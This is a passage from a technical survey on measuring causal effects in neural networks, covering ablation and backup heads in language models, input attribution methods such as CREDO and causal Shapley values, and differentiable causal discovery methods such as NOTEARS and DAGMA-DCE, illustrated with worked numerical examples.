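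The 12B model repairs much less of the damage than the smaller ones. Its copy-suppression heads reduce the intact model's margin by only about 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the 410M model, so there is less suppression to remove. This part of the result fits the standing-opposition account well. Backups still matter, since preventing their response raises the harm by 0.30 logits. Yet the direct contributions of the surviving heads outside the suppressor group rise by a net 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many heads respond and their changes may partly cancel, but they haven't tested this.

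### What replaces the ablated output

Both the direct and the total effect of an ablation depend on whether the researcher replaces the component's output with zeros (*zero ablation*), its average output (*mean ablation*) or its output on another input (*resample ablation*).

Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one, with an average of 4, and each unit of activation directly adds 0.5 to the margin. A later component subtracts 0.3 from the margin for each unit of the first component's activation.

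| Replacement | New activation | Direct effect | Total effect | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Value on the matching statement | 3 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Value on an unrelated text | 1 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −3 |
| Zero | 0 | −2.5 | −1.0 | −4 |

The direct effect varies fivefold for the same model. Zero ablation, which seems the most natural way to remove a component, pushes the activation far outside the range between the two statements. The later unit repairs 60% of the damage in every row because the example is linear. Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses in real models level off outside the range from 1 to −1, so the repaired share can change too.

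It is easy to misjudge the repair by comparing effects that have different baselines. Passing the component's original output through the unembedding gives a direct contribution of 2.5, which is what zero ablation removes. Subtracting the 0.2 fall caused by mean ablation from this 2.5 would suggest 2.3 of repair, when the later unit supplied only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda's formula avoids this mistake because it uses the *change* in the direct effect.

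Even a single method can amount to a different intervention on each prompt. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, the typical dose of mean ablation was close to 0 for both name movers, but it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of the prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8% for head 9.9. Resampling has a similar problem, because each substitute prompt gives a different result. McGrath and colleagues found that resampling removed a layer's direct contribution on average, but the results varied so much that they needed many substitutes.

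The ablation method also affects how much repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where it mattered most. The remaining logits grew on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token and only the normalisation could change in response.

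Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, below Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%. They point out that swapping an activation doesn't shrink the residual stream as deletion does, so their figure doesn't apply to ordinary ablations. But normalisation can't explain the backups in GPT-2 Small. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its original scale, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects, and the method separated them from other heads better than before.

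Some findings hold across methods. Gong and colleagues repeated their search using zeros, averages, resampled outputs and random values as replacements, and backup heads outranked other heads 94% to 97% of the time. Ranking by ordinary ablation was less stable, at 60% to 75%.

### Why a small total effect doesn't mean a component is idle

In the example y = p + (1 − p) × b, both p and its backup b look irrelevant when ablated alone. Initially, p produces the whole output, but setting it to 0 leaves y at 1 because b then produces the output instead. Someone who ablated the two components one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but ablating both reduces y to 0.

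GPT-2 Small shows a milder version of this behavior. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. Ablating these heads one at a time therefore understates their combined effect.

A small total effect shows that deleting the component alone will change the output little on prompts like those tested. To find out whether the component was doing anything in the intact model, researchers can compare its total effect with its direct effect, or ablate it while holding later components at their original outputs. If the direct effect is large, the component was contributing and something else made up for its removal.

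Neither check will find a dormant backup such as b, whose direct and total effects are both zero until p fails. Finding it requires ablating b and p together. Gong and colleagues' method makes this search computationally practical by testing each candidate only twice, but the researcher must already know which main components to remove.

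## How does one input affect a prediction when the inputs affect one another?

Changing one component of a network can change later ones, but changing one input of an ordinary feedforward network doesn't change the other inputs. Yet the things the inputs describe often affect one another. For example, a network that predicts savings may have separate inputs for education and income, and more education usually raises a person's income. Education's effect on the prediction then depends on whether income changes with it.

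### Average effects when inputs are unconnected

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat a trained network as a structural causal model and remove its hidden units by substitution, which leaves the prediction as a single function of the inputs. To measure the effect of setting one input to a particular value, they average the prediction over the values that the other inputs take in the data, then subtract a baseline:

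average causal effect = average prediction with the input set to that value − baseline

The baseline is the mean of the same average over the input's whole range, with every value weighted equally.

Running the network on all the data for each value of an input would be slow, so the method approximates the average prediction from the function's curvature and the inputs' means and covariances. Suppose the prediction is a + b², and b has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. Setting a to 1 gives an average of 1 + 3² + ½ × 2 × 4 = 14, where the factor of 2 is the second derivative of b². The approximation is exact here because the function is quadratic.

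All of this assumes that setting one input leaves the others unchanged. Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that inputs may be correlated because they share hidden causes, but don't cause one another. This assumption is reasonable for images, since painting over one patch of a picture doesn't alter the pixels around it. It fails for a recurrent network that uses its own output as its next input. For those networks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the input in every training sequence and rerun the network so that later inputs can change as a result.

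In one experiment, they trained a small recurrent network to classify long sequences whose labels depended on the first three entries, and it reached 98.94% accuracy. Their method gave the third entry an effect of zero, while integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a baseline input, gave it a positive effect. They then replaced each entry in turn with noise in a million test sequences. The network's prediction changed 1,956 times for the first entry, 9 times for the second and never for the third. Their method had therefore correctly measured the third entry's effect on the prediction as zero, even though that entry helped to determine the true label.

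### A worked example

Suppose a network predicts savings from years of education, E, and annual income, I, with both money amounts in thousands of dollars:

predicted savings = 0.5 × I − E

Suppose also that each extra year of education raises income by 4:

I = 4 × E + U

where U stands for everything else that affects income and averages 2. Someone with 12 years of education and an income of 50 has predicted savings of 25 − 12 = 13. With one more year of education and the same income, the prediction is 12. If income rises to 54, as the second equation implies, the prediction is 14.

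- Partial derivative (direct effect): −1
- Total derivative (total effect): −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1

The average causal effect defined by Chattopadhyay and colleagues reflects the partial derivative. If education ranges from 8 to 16 years and income averages 50, the baseline is 13. Setting education to 16 without changing income gives an average prediction of 25 − 16 = 9, so the effect is −4. If everybody really had 16 years of education, however, income would average 66 and the average prediction would be 33 − 16 = 17, which is 4 above the baseline.

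The figure of −4 correctly describes how the prediction changes when somebody edits only the education entry. It has the wrong sign as a forecast of how predictions would change if people studied for longer. It also relies on the network's output for long educations and low incomes, a combination that may be rare in the training data.

Differentiating the network gives the −1 and the 0.5. The 4 is a fact about people, and it has to come from somewhere else.

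### Training a network to match known effects

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) applies Pearl's controlled, natural and total effects with the network's prediction as the outcome. Its one change is to average the controlled direct effect over the values the other inputs take in the data, instead of holding those inputs at a single chosen level.

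They prove that the slope of each average effect is an average of derivatives. Both direct effects use the partial derivative, but they evaluate it at different points. If the prediction were 0.1 × education × income, its partial derivative with respect to education would be 0.1 × income. At the average income in the data, 50, the controlled direct effect would be 5 per year of education. With 8 years of education as the baseline, income would average 34, so the natural direct effect would be 3.4 per year.

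For the total effect, the slope is the average total derivative. We calculate it with Werbos's chain rule, using some terms from the network and others from equations for the mediators. Calculating the controlled direct effect requires no causal knowledge, because we can set every input. Calculating the other two effects requires knowing which inputs are mediators and how they respond. It also requires that no unmeasured variable affects both an input and its mediators. Training data alone generally can't identify the mediators, because different causal diagrams can fit the same data.

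The method, called CREDO, adds a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = max(0, |network's derivative − expected derivative| − tolerance)

If an expert believes that education has no direct effect on savings, the expected derivative is 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, a derivative of −1 then incurs a penalty of 0.9, and training pushes the derivative towards zero. To control the total effect, CREDO uses the total derivative instead and estimates the mediators' equations with separate regressions. Experts often know only the shape of an effect, such as a steady rise. In that case, CREDO tries several slopes and keeps the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out data.

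Kancheti and colleagues tested this on data from a known causal model of grape growing, in which potassium and polyphenols have no direct effect on yield but do have a small total effect. The table shows the typical error in the network's effects.

| Effect | Ordinary training | CREDO |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium, controlled direct | 0.216 | 0.000 |
| Potassium, total | 0.303 | 0.016 |
| Polyphenols, controlled direct | 0.273 | 0.000 |
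| Polyphenols, total | 0.325 | 0.008 |

Controlling the direct effects lowered accuracy from 82.95% to 82.60%, and controlling the total effects lowered it to 82.10%. Accuracy fell further on Boston house prices, from 88.2% to 85.3%. Robustness improved somewhat. With heavy noise added to data on cars' fuel consumption, CREDO was right 79.74% of the time and ordinary training 68.35%, although ordinary training did slightly better with light noise.

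These results mostly show that the network learns the effects its trainers ask for, which it would also do if they asked for the wrong ones. A drop in accuracy is only a weak sign that the requested effect is wrong. In a synthetic dataset with a true slope of 2, asking for a slope of 2 gave the highest accuracy, 87.60%. Asking for a slope of 1 still gave 86.95%, almost the same as the 87.00% when no slope was requested.

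Fairness is one of the intended uses, and the results were mixed. Kancheti and colleagues trained a network on data about reoffending, aiming for race to have no direct effect on its predictions. They then compared how often different groups received favourable predictions, using a ratio where 1 means equal rates. The ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for Native American defendants but fell from 0.95 to 0.84 for Asian defendants.

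### Connecting the inputs

CREDO keeps the equation for income outside the network. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* puts such equations inside the network by connecting the input units according to a causal diagram. In its main example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job. Status affects education and job, and education affects job, so the network has a connection for each of these three effects. Changing the status input then changes the education and job inputs before the hidden layers use them.

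Each pass through the data has two phases. The first freezes the new connections and trains the rest of the network on the recorded inputs. The second gives the network only the inputs with no causes in the diagram (here, status), calculates the others through the new connections, and trains all the weights together. A penalty on the squared gap between calculated and recorded values keeps the new connections close to the real relationships. If the network calculates 14 years of education for someone who had 16, the two-year gap adds 4 times a constant to the loss.

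After training, researchers can measure both the direct and natural indirect effects of status. The main experiments compared how closely this method and four others estimated the true total effects.

The table gives the average errors of the new method and three of the others. The fourth, causal Shapley values, is covered below.

| Data | Integrated gradients | Average causal effect | CREDO | Connected inputs |
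|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Fuel consumption | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung disease | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Protein signalling | 1.05 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

The improvement is large on protein signalling, but on lung disease it is well within the variation between runs (±0.33). Nobody knows the true causal diagram for fuel consumption, so the researchers drew one from domain knowledge and asked GPT-3.5 to check each arrow. The "true" effects in that row are only as accurate as this diagram. The method also assumes no hidden common causes.

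The synthetic data include a variable, W, that affects the outcome only through other inputs. Removing W's connections to those inputs doubled the error in its total effect, from 0.04 to 0.08, so the connections help. But the error in W's indirect effect was 3.09, even though its true indirect and total effects are equal. Unless the two errors are on different scales, the network must have estimated the total effect accurately but divided it wrongly, learning a large direct effect that offsets most of the error in the indirect effect.

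### Sharing the credit for one prediction

A *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, gives each input a share of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. To calculate it, we set the inputs to their actual values one at a time and credit each with the resulting change in the prediction. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. In the *marginal* version, the inputs not yet set keep their usual distribution. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) instead lets them respond to the inputs already set, as they would in the world.

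A person with 16 years of education is expected to have an income of 66. If their income is 60, their predicted savings are 30 − 16 = 14, one more than the average of 13. In the education column below, the direct part comes first and the indirect part second.

| Order | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Education first | −4 + 8 = 4 | −3 |
| Income first | −4 + 0 = −4 | 5 |
| Average (causal Shapley value) | −4 + 4 = 0 | 1 |

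Setting education first raises expected income by 16, which adds 8 to the prediction. Setting income to the person's actual value then subtracts 3. If income is set first, it is already fixed when education changes, so education has no indirect effect. The marginal values are then −4 and 5, the same as in the second row.

Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bicycle rentals in Washington, using a model built from decision trees instead of a neural network. They compared two days in 2012 when the temperature was about 13 °C, 10 October and 3 December, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. With marginal values, both predictions were attributed almost entirely to temperature. With causal values, they were also attributed to the season, which distinguished a day that was cool for October from one that was mild for December.

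Another option is to use only orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give education 4 and income −3. This suits a clear sequence of events, but Heskes and colleagues show that it is fragile. Suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes/no inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a share of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the shares to 0 and 1/2, even though the inputs and the network behave as before.

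A causal Shapley value differs from a total effect, although Heskes and colleagues present it as an estimate of one. In the example, education gets a share of 0, yet raising it from 12 years to 16 raises expected savings by 4. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* also notes this difference, which weakens its own comparison. On total effects in the synthetic data, its connected network had an error of 0.06, against 0.26 for causal Shapley values, but Shapley values measure a different quantity. On indirect effects, which the connections were meant to capture, the errors were 1.67 and 1.72, so the connections brought almost no improvement.

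### Is changing the input already a complete intervention?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had already argued against using relationships among real-world features to explain an algorithm. They distinguish a feature of a person from the number entered into the program. The program's output depends only on the numbers, and changing one number doesn't change another, so setting an input is a complete intervention on the network. The remaining inputs keep their usual distribution, which gives the marginal Shapley values.

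They were arguing most directly against a third version, the *conditional* Shapley value, which uses correlations to estimate the inputs not yet set. Suppose a function returns its first input and ignores the second. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. When both are 1, the conditional version assigns 1/4 to each, so the second input gets half the credit even though the function never uses it. The marginal version assigns 1/2 to the first input and 0 to the second.

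Causal Shapley values avoid part of this problem. If the inputs match because of a hidden common cause, the second input's value is zero. But if the second feature causes the first in the world, its value is again a quarter, and researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake. Janzing and colleagues would call the second input irrelevant to the algorithm. Heskes and colleagues reply that marginal Shapley values leave out root causes that act indirectly, such as genetic markers, and that people usually want an explanation to include them.

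Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models. They defined the true value for each input as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is a direct effect. Marginal values came closer to this than conditional ones did, but since the true value was defined as a direct effect, the result couldn't show that explanations should report direct effects.

The objection is correct about the network. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's network uses an applicant's race needs the direct effect, and a causal diagram of society would not help. But an applicant who asks how four more years of study would change the prediction needs the total effect, which depends on the population as well as the network. If an extra year of education raised income by 1 instead of 4, the total effect would be −0.5 with the same network.

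If each extra year of education raised income by exactly 2, the total effect on the prediction would be zero. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest difference between the outcome distributions that any two settings of the feature produce. With the prediction as the outcome, education would have no causal relevance if the intervention is to give people more schooling. It would have a lot if the intervention is to edit only the years of education on the form, because the network subtracts 1 for each year. Anyone who reports an input's "causal effect" on a prediction therefore needs to say which intervention they mean.

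### Finding the causes of a single decision

Some explanations need a list of causes instead of a number. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) gives a method for finding these causes when the inputs affect one another. It uses Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition, in which a set of features is an *actual cause* of a prediction if changing those features would have changed the prediction, possibly with some other features held at their actual values, and no smaller set would do.

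In their example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and any score of at least 0.5 counts as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The method finds two causes:

- *High expenses.* Without them, the score drops to 0.41.
- *Negative cashflow*, with unsecured exposure held at "no". In this applicant's case, removing the negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure, which would keep the score high.

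The second cause has a direct effect large enough to change the decision, but the mediator's response cancels it.

Finding every cause can take a lot of computation. Each feature can be part of the candidate cause, stay at its actual value or follow its equation, so n features allow up to 3ⁿ combinations, or about 23 trillion for 28 features. Instead of testing each combination separately, Strobel and colleagues calculate the range of scores that a group of combinations could produce. If every score in the range would leave the decision unchanged, they discard the group. If every score would change it, they have found a cause. Otherwise they split the group and try again.

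With a limit of three minutes per case, the method finished every test with up to 28 features, while checking every combination was feasible only up to 20. The method ran out of time on a third of the tests with 30 features and all of those with 34. Whenever both methods finished, they found the same causes. Of the completed cases, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so an explanation that gives a single cause will often leave out others that are just as valid.

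Strobel and colleagues also applied it to a network that flags households in the US food assistance programme for a review of their benefits. The median household had 23 causes. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of the causes found were spurious according to their causal diagram. Many of the others can be valid but larger than necessary. In the synthetic tests, 74.3% of the causes found under independence contained a smaller one.

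The method handles only yes/no features, so income must be coded as "high" or "not high". It also takes the causal diagram as given, and a cause that is spurious under one diagram may be genuine under another. Strobel and colleagues could draw the diagram for food assistance from the programme's published eligibility rules, but no comparable rules specify how education affects income.

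## Can the weights of a trained network be read as causal effects in the world?

The savings example needed an equation for how education affects income, and the network could not provide it. More data or a better network may not provide it either. Data from passive observation are usually consistent with several causal models, and networks that predict equally well can imply different effects for the same intervention.

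### Two models with the same fit

Suppose X causes Y through the equation Y = 2X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Y then has variance 2² × 1 + 1 = 5, and its covariance with X is 2. Someone who believes Y causes X can fit the same data with X = 0.4Y + noise. The coefficient is the covariance divided by the variance of Y, 2/5, and the new noise term has variance 1 − 0.4² × 5 = 0.2.

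| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Y = 2X + noise | X = 0.4Y + noise |
| Variance of the noise | 1 | 0.2 |
| Variances of X and Y | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Covariance | 2 | 2 |
| Effect on Y of raising X by 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Effect on X of raising Y by 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two models give the same probability to any dataset. They are *observationally equivalent*, and more data of this kind can't favour either one. A network trained to predict X from Y would learn a weight of 0.4, and no other predictor would have a smaller average squared error, even though raising Y would not change X.

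Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, proved that this problem almost always arises. They studied *neural causal models*, which are structural causal models in which a feedforward network calculates each variable from its causes and some random inputs. For every structural causal model, there is a neural one that matches it on both observations and interventions. But training on observations alone doesn't identify that network. Matching a causal system on observations guarantees a match on interventions only for a set of systems with *measure zero*, so a system chosen at random would almost never be one of them.

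The proof covers variables with a finite number of possible values. For example, suppose two yes/no variables, X and Y, are each "yes" half the time and agree 90% of the time. X could determine Y, Y could determine X, or an unrecorded variable could determine both. If somebody forces X to be "yes", Y will be "yes" 90% of the time in the first case but only 50% in the other two.

Xia and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by adding a causal diagram. Their algorithm trains two networks that fit both the data and the diagram, one to maximize the effect in question and one to minimize it. If both networks give the same effect, the data and the diagram together determine it. In the example, both networks give 90% when the diagram has only an arrow from X to Y. When the diagram also allows a hidden common cause, they give 95% and 45%, so the data and the diagram don't determine the effect.

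### Networks built as causal graphs

*Causal discovery* means trying to infer the diagram itself from data. The number of possible diagrams grows extremely fast with the number of variables, from 29,281 graphs without cycles for five variables to more than 10³⁶ for fourteen (Waxman, Butler and Djurić, 2024, *DAGMA-DCE*). *DAGs with NO TEARS* (Zheng, Aragam and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method, NOTEARS, that gradually adjusts a table of weights, much as training adjusts a neural network, instead of searching through the graphs one at a time.

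Each variable has a linear equation, and the weight w in row i and column j of the table W is the coefficient of variable i in the equation for variable j. The method minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, under the constraint that the graph has no cycles:

h(W) = trace(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

Here d is the number of variables, W ∘ W is the table of squared weights, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix exponential is a weighted sum of the table's powers, which cover paths of every length, as in the path formula for total effects. The diagonal entries cover paths that return to their starting point, so h is zero only if no such paths exist. If X affects Y with a weight of 2 and Y affects X with a weight of 0.4, h is about 0.675. Setting either weight to zero makes h zero. Because h changes smoothly, ordinary optimisation software can reduce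 it step by step.

In this linear model, a weight is a structural coefficient, like one of Wright's path coefficients. If the graph is right and the assumptions hold, the weight is the direct effect of one variable on another in the world, and the path formula gives the total effects. The weights in an ordinary network are different because its hidden units don't correspond to anything the data describe.

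### From many weights to one edge

Nonlinear versions of NOTEARS usually train a separate network to predict each variable from the others. Many weights then connect each pair of variables, and researchers have to combine them into a single number for the edge between them.

*Gradient-Based Neural DAG Learning* (Lachapelle, Brouillard and colleagues, 2019) introduced GraN-DAG, a method that multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds the products. If the sum is zero, every path contains a zero weight, so the output can't depend on that input. This is enough to rule out cycles, but the size of the sum doesn't measure the input's effect on the output. For example, if two hidden units both compute ReLU(x) and their weights to the output are 3 and −3, the sum is 3 + 3 = 6, although x has no effect on the output.

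*Learning Sparse Nonparametric DAGs* (Zheng, Dan and colleagues, 2019) starts from a better definition of an edge, the overall size of a partial derivative, which is zero exactly when one variable's equation doesn't depend on the other variable. But the paper's neural network version, NOTEARS-MLP, uses the length of the vector of weights from an input to the first hidden layer. If all these weights are zero, the input has no effect. Otherwise the length depends on the arbitrary scale of the hidden units, so two networks that compute the same function can give the same edge different strengths.

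DAG-GNN (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) keeps a single weight for each pair of variables. A neural network then transforms the result, so if the transformation is invertible, the weights describe linear effects among the transformed variables, not the measured ones. For example, if the transformation is an exponential and the weight from the logarithm of X to the logarithm of Y is 2, then Y = X², ignoring noise. Raising X from 1 to 2 raises Y by 3, and raising X from 2 to 3 raises Y by 5, so neither effect equals the weight of 2.

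Researchers still treat first-layer weights as measures of causal strength. In *Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) define an edge by the length of the first-layer weight vector and say that this length "quantifies the causal influence" of one variable on another. *Causal Explainability of Machine Learning in Heart Failure Prediction* (2025) uses the same measure to infer causal relationships from health records.

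### Replacing the weights with a derivative

Waxman and colleagues proved that first-layer weights can be arbitrarily misleading about the strength of an effect. With sigmoid units, these weights can be as small as one likes while the derivative of the output with respect to the input is as large as one likes, because later weights can compensate. With ReLU units, rescaling the weights can give a non-zero first-layer vector any positive length without changing the network's output.

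Their method, DAGMA-DCE, calculates the derivative directly:

strength of the edge from i to j = √(average of (∂fⱼ/∂xᵢ)²)

where fⱼ is the network that predicts variable j and the average is over the data. This measures a direct effect, and for a linear equation it is the absolute value of the coefficient. Squaring prevents positive and negative slopes from cancelling. If Y = X² and X has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the slope 2X averages 0, but the strength of the edge is 2. The drawback is that the measure doesn't show the direction of an effect.

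Waxman and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data from a linear system with ten variables, where they knew the correct coefficients. They compared it with DAGMA, a faster relative of NOTEARS that they had tuned to match those coefficients as closely as possible. DAGMA found the right graph apart from one extra edge, but its edge strengths had no clear relation to the coefficients, overestimating some and underestimating others. DAGMA-DCE recovered the whole graph, and its strengths were much closer to the coefficients.

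On nonlinear data, DAGMA-DCE generally found more accurate graphs than DAGMA or NOTEARS-MLP when each variable was a sum of separate functions of its causes. When neural networks generated the data, it was only competitive with them. The two measures of edge strength ranked edges differently, with average rank correlations of 0.53 on the first kind of data and 0.74 on the second. DAGMA-DCE was slower than DAGMA but faster than NOTEARS-MLP. All the tests used simulated data, so they don't show how well the method measures effects in a real system.

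### The assumptions behind a causal edge

A derivative measures how a fitted equation's output responds to its inputs, but the equation may still use an effect as an input to predict its cause. In the Gaussian example, a derivative-based measure would give 2 for one model and 0.4 for the other, and each number would correctly describe its model.

Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, nobody can recover a causal graph from observations alone, so the methods assume that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones and that there are no causal cycles. They also need restrictions on the equations or the noise to rule out alternative graphs. For example, Zheng and colleagues point out that the graph is generally identifiable if the effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, or if the noise is additive and the effects are nonlinear.

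A small change to the first example shows how non-Gaussian noise can help. Let X and the noise each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, which keeps their variances at 1, and let Y = 2X + noise as before. Y is then −3, −1, 1 or 3. The best linear prediction of X from Y is still 0.4Y, but the errors now have a pattern:

| Y | X | 0.4Y | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −1 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
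| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

When we predict X from Y, the value of Y determines the error, so the error can't be independent noise. When we predict Y from X, the error is −1 or 1 with equal probability whatever X is. If we assume that one variable causes the other through a linear equation with independent noise, X must be the cause.

Without that assumption, the pattern proves much less, because a hidden variable that determines both X and Y could also have produced it. In the lung cancer example, a method that had data on teeth and cancer but not on smoking would probably draw an edge between teeth and cancer, because an edge is the only way it can represent a correlation. Calculating the edge's strength more accurately wouldn't make it causal.

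### How the units of measurement can decide the direction

NOTEARS and similar methods recovered graphs from simulated data remarkably well. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that much of this success could have come from the scales of the variables.

To compare two directions, a least-squares method adds the variance of the variable with no causes to the variance left unexplained in the other. For Y = 2X + noise, the sums are:

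| Scale | X → Y | Y → X | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 0.2 = 5.2 | X → Y |
| Both variables rescaled to a variance of 1 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | Neither |
| X multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Y → X |

On the original scale, the method gives the right direction even though the data are Gaussian. That answer would be justified if we knew that the two noise terms had equal variances on that scale, because the reverse model fits only with noise variances of 5 and 0.2. But recording X in millimetres instead of centimetres would reverse the answer, although the choice of unit doesn't affect which variable causes the other.

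In typical simulations, variances tend to grow from causes to effects because each variable adds its own noise to the variation it gets from its causes. Researchers also usually draw coefficients at random with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so two-thirds of them are above 1 in absolute value and amplify that variation. Reisach and colleagues measured the share of directed paths that end at a variable with higher variance than the one they start from. This share averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, whereas it would be 0.5 if variance carried no information about the causal order.

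Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and a related method, GOLEM, on the raw data. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer found the correct graph. On real measurements of signalling proteins, the share of paths with rising variance was only 0.57, and the methods showed no consistent advantage.

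Rescaling doesn't fully fix the benchmarks. In a simulated chain of causes, correlations between neighbouring variables tend to get stronger along the chain, because the variation inherited from earlier variables grows relative to the noise added at each step. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing a chain's direction from this pattern works better than chance, even after rescaling.

### Where causal discovery stood in 2025 and 2026

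*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods when eight common assumptions failed, in more than 70,000 runs on simulated data. The table gives the average number of edges one would have to add, remove or reverse to correct a graph of ten variables with linear effects. PC and GES are older methods that don't use this kind of continuous optimisation.

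| Method | Assumptions hold | Hidden common causes | Measurement error | Variables rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.0 |
| DAGMA (linear) | 1.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 30.7 |
| PC | 12.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| Random graph | 25.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 | 26.7 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that the newer methods are robust except to rescaling. Here "robust" means that these methods did as well as or better than the others, but their graphs could still become much less accurate. For example, NOTEARS made more than five times as many errors when there were hidden common causes. The test conditions were also favorable, because Yi and colleagues used the settings that worked best for each method on each dataset, and nobody can choose those settings without knowing the true graph.

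Sorting by variance did much worse than NOTEARS here, even when the assumptions held, so NOTEARS must use more information than the order of the variances. But NOTEARS did so badly after rescaling that the result confirms it depends heavily on the original scale. The nonlinear methods had mixed results, with errors rising from 12.4 to 16.1 for NOTEARS-MLP and falling from 12.7 to 10.0 for GraN-DAG. Yi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Deng and colleagues that a suitable loss function can make the linear methods independent of scale.

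*Differentiable Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) uses a different kind of evidence. It optimises a graph to match the conditional independences in the data, meaning which variables become unrelated once others are known, and reports better results than competing methods on the protein data. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) argues that the usual assumptions can bias the results for yes/no variables, and looks for the graph with the fewest edges. Researchers were still working on speed in *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) and on guarantees for limited samples in *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026).

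Another approach adds expert knowledge. Wang and colleagues let experts specify which edges should or shouldn't exist, then check these claims against the data, because experts can be wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, asked experts to correct a discovered graph, then built a network with one unit for each variable in the graph. The network predicted better than its competitors on a range of standard datasets. Better predictions are useful, but they aren't strong evidence that the graph is right, since a model with an arrow reversed can predict just as well.

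### One table, two kinds of effect

Even when every arrow is right, the coefficients are easy to misread. Medical papers often list all of a regression's coefficients in one table, which encourages readers to compare them as if they measured the same kind of effect. Westreich and Greenland (2013) called this mistake the Table 2 fallacy, after the table where these papers usually print their main results.

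Their example is a study of HIV infection as a cause of stroke that adjusts for smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the risk of HIV, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. If there is no other confounding, the coefficient for HIV measures its total effect, but the coefficients for smoking and age in the same table measure only direct effects. The smoking coefficient leaves out any effect that smoking has through HIV, and the age coefficient leaves out the effects of age through both smoking and HIV.

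The savings example has the same structure. Suppose its two equations are true of people as well as of the network:

- savings = 0.5 × income − education + noise
- income = 4 × education + other causes

The coefficient for income, 0.5, is income's total effect on savings, because nothing in the model lies between the two. The coefficient for education, −1, is only education's direct effect, and education's total effect is 1. Anyone who read both coefficients as total effects would be right about income but get the sign wrong for education.

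Confounding can also differ from one coefficient to the next. Researchers studying the effect of HIV on stroke choose which other variables to include so as to remove confounding from that effect. The effect of smoking may still be confounded, for example by diet, if diet is related to smoking and stroke but not to HIV. The coefficient for smoking could then be wrong even as an estimate of a direct effect.

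### Large weights that only cancel noise

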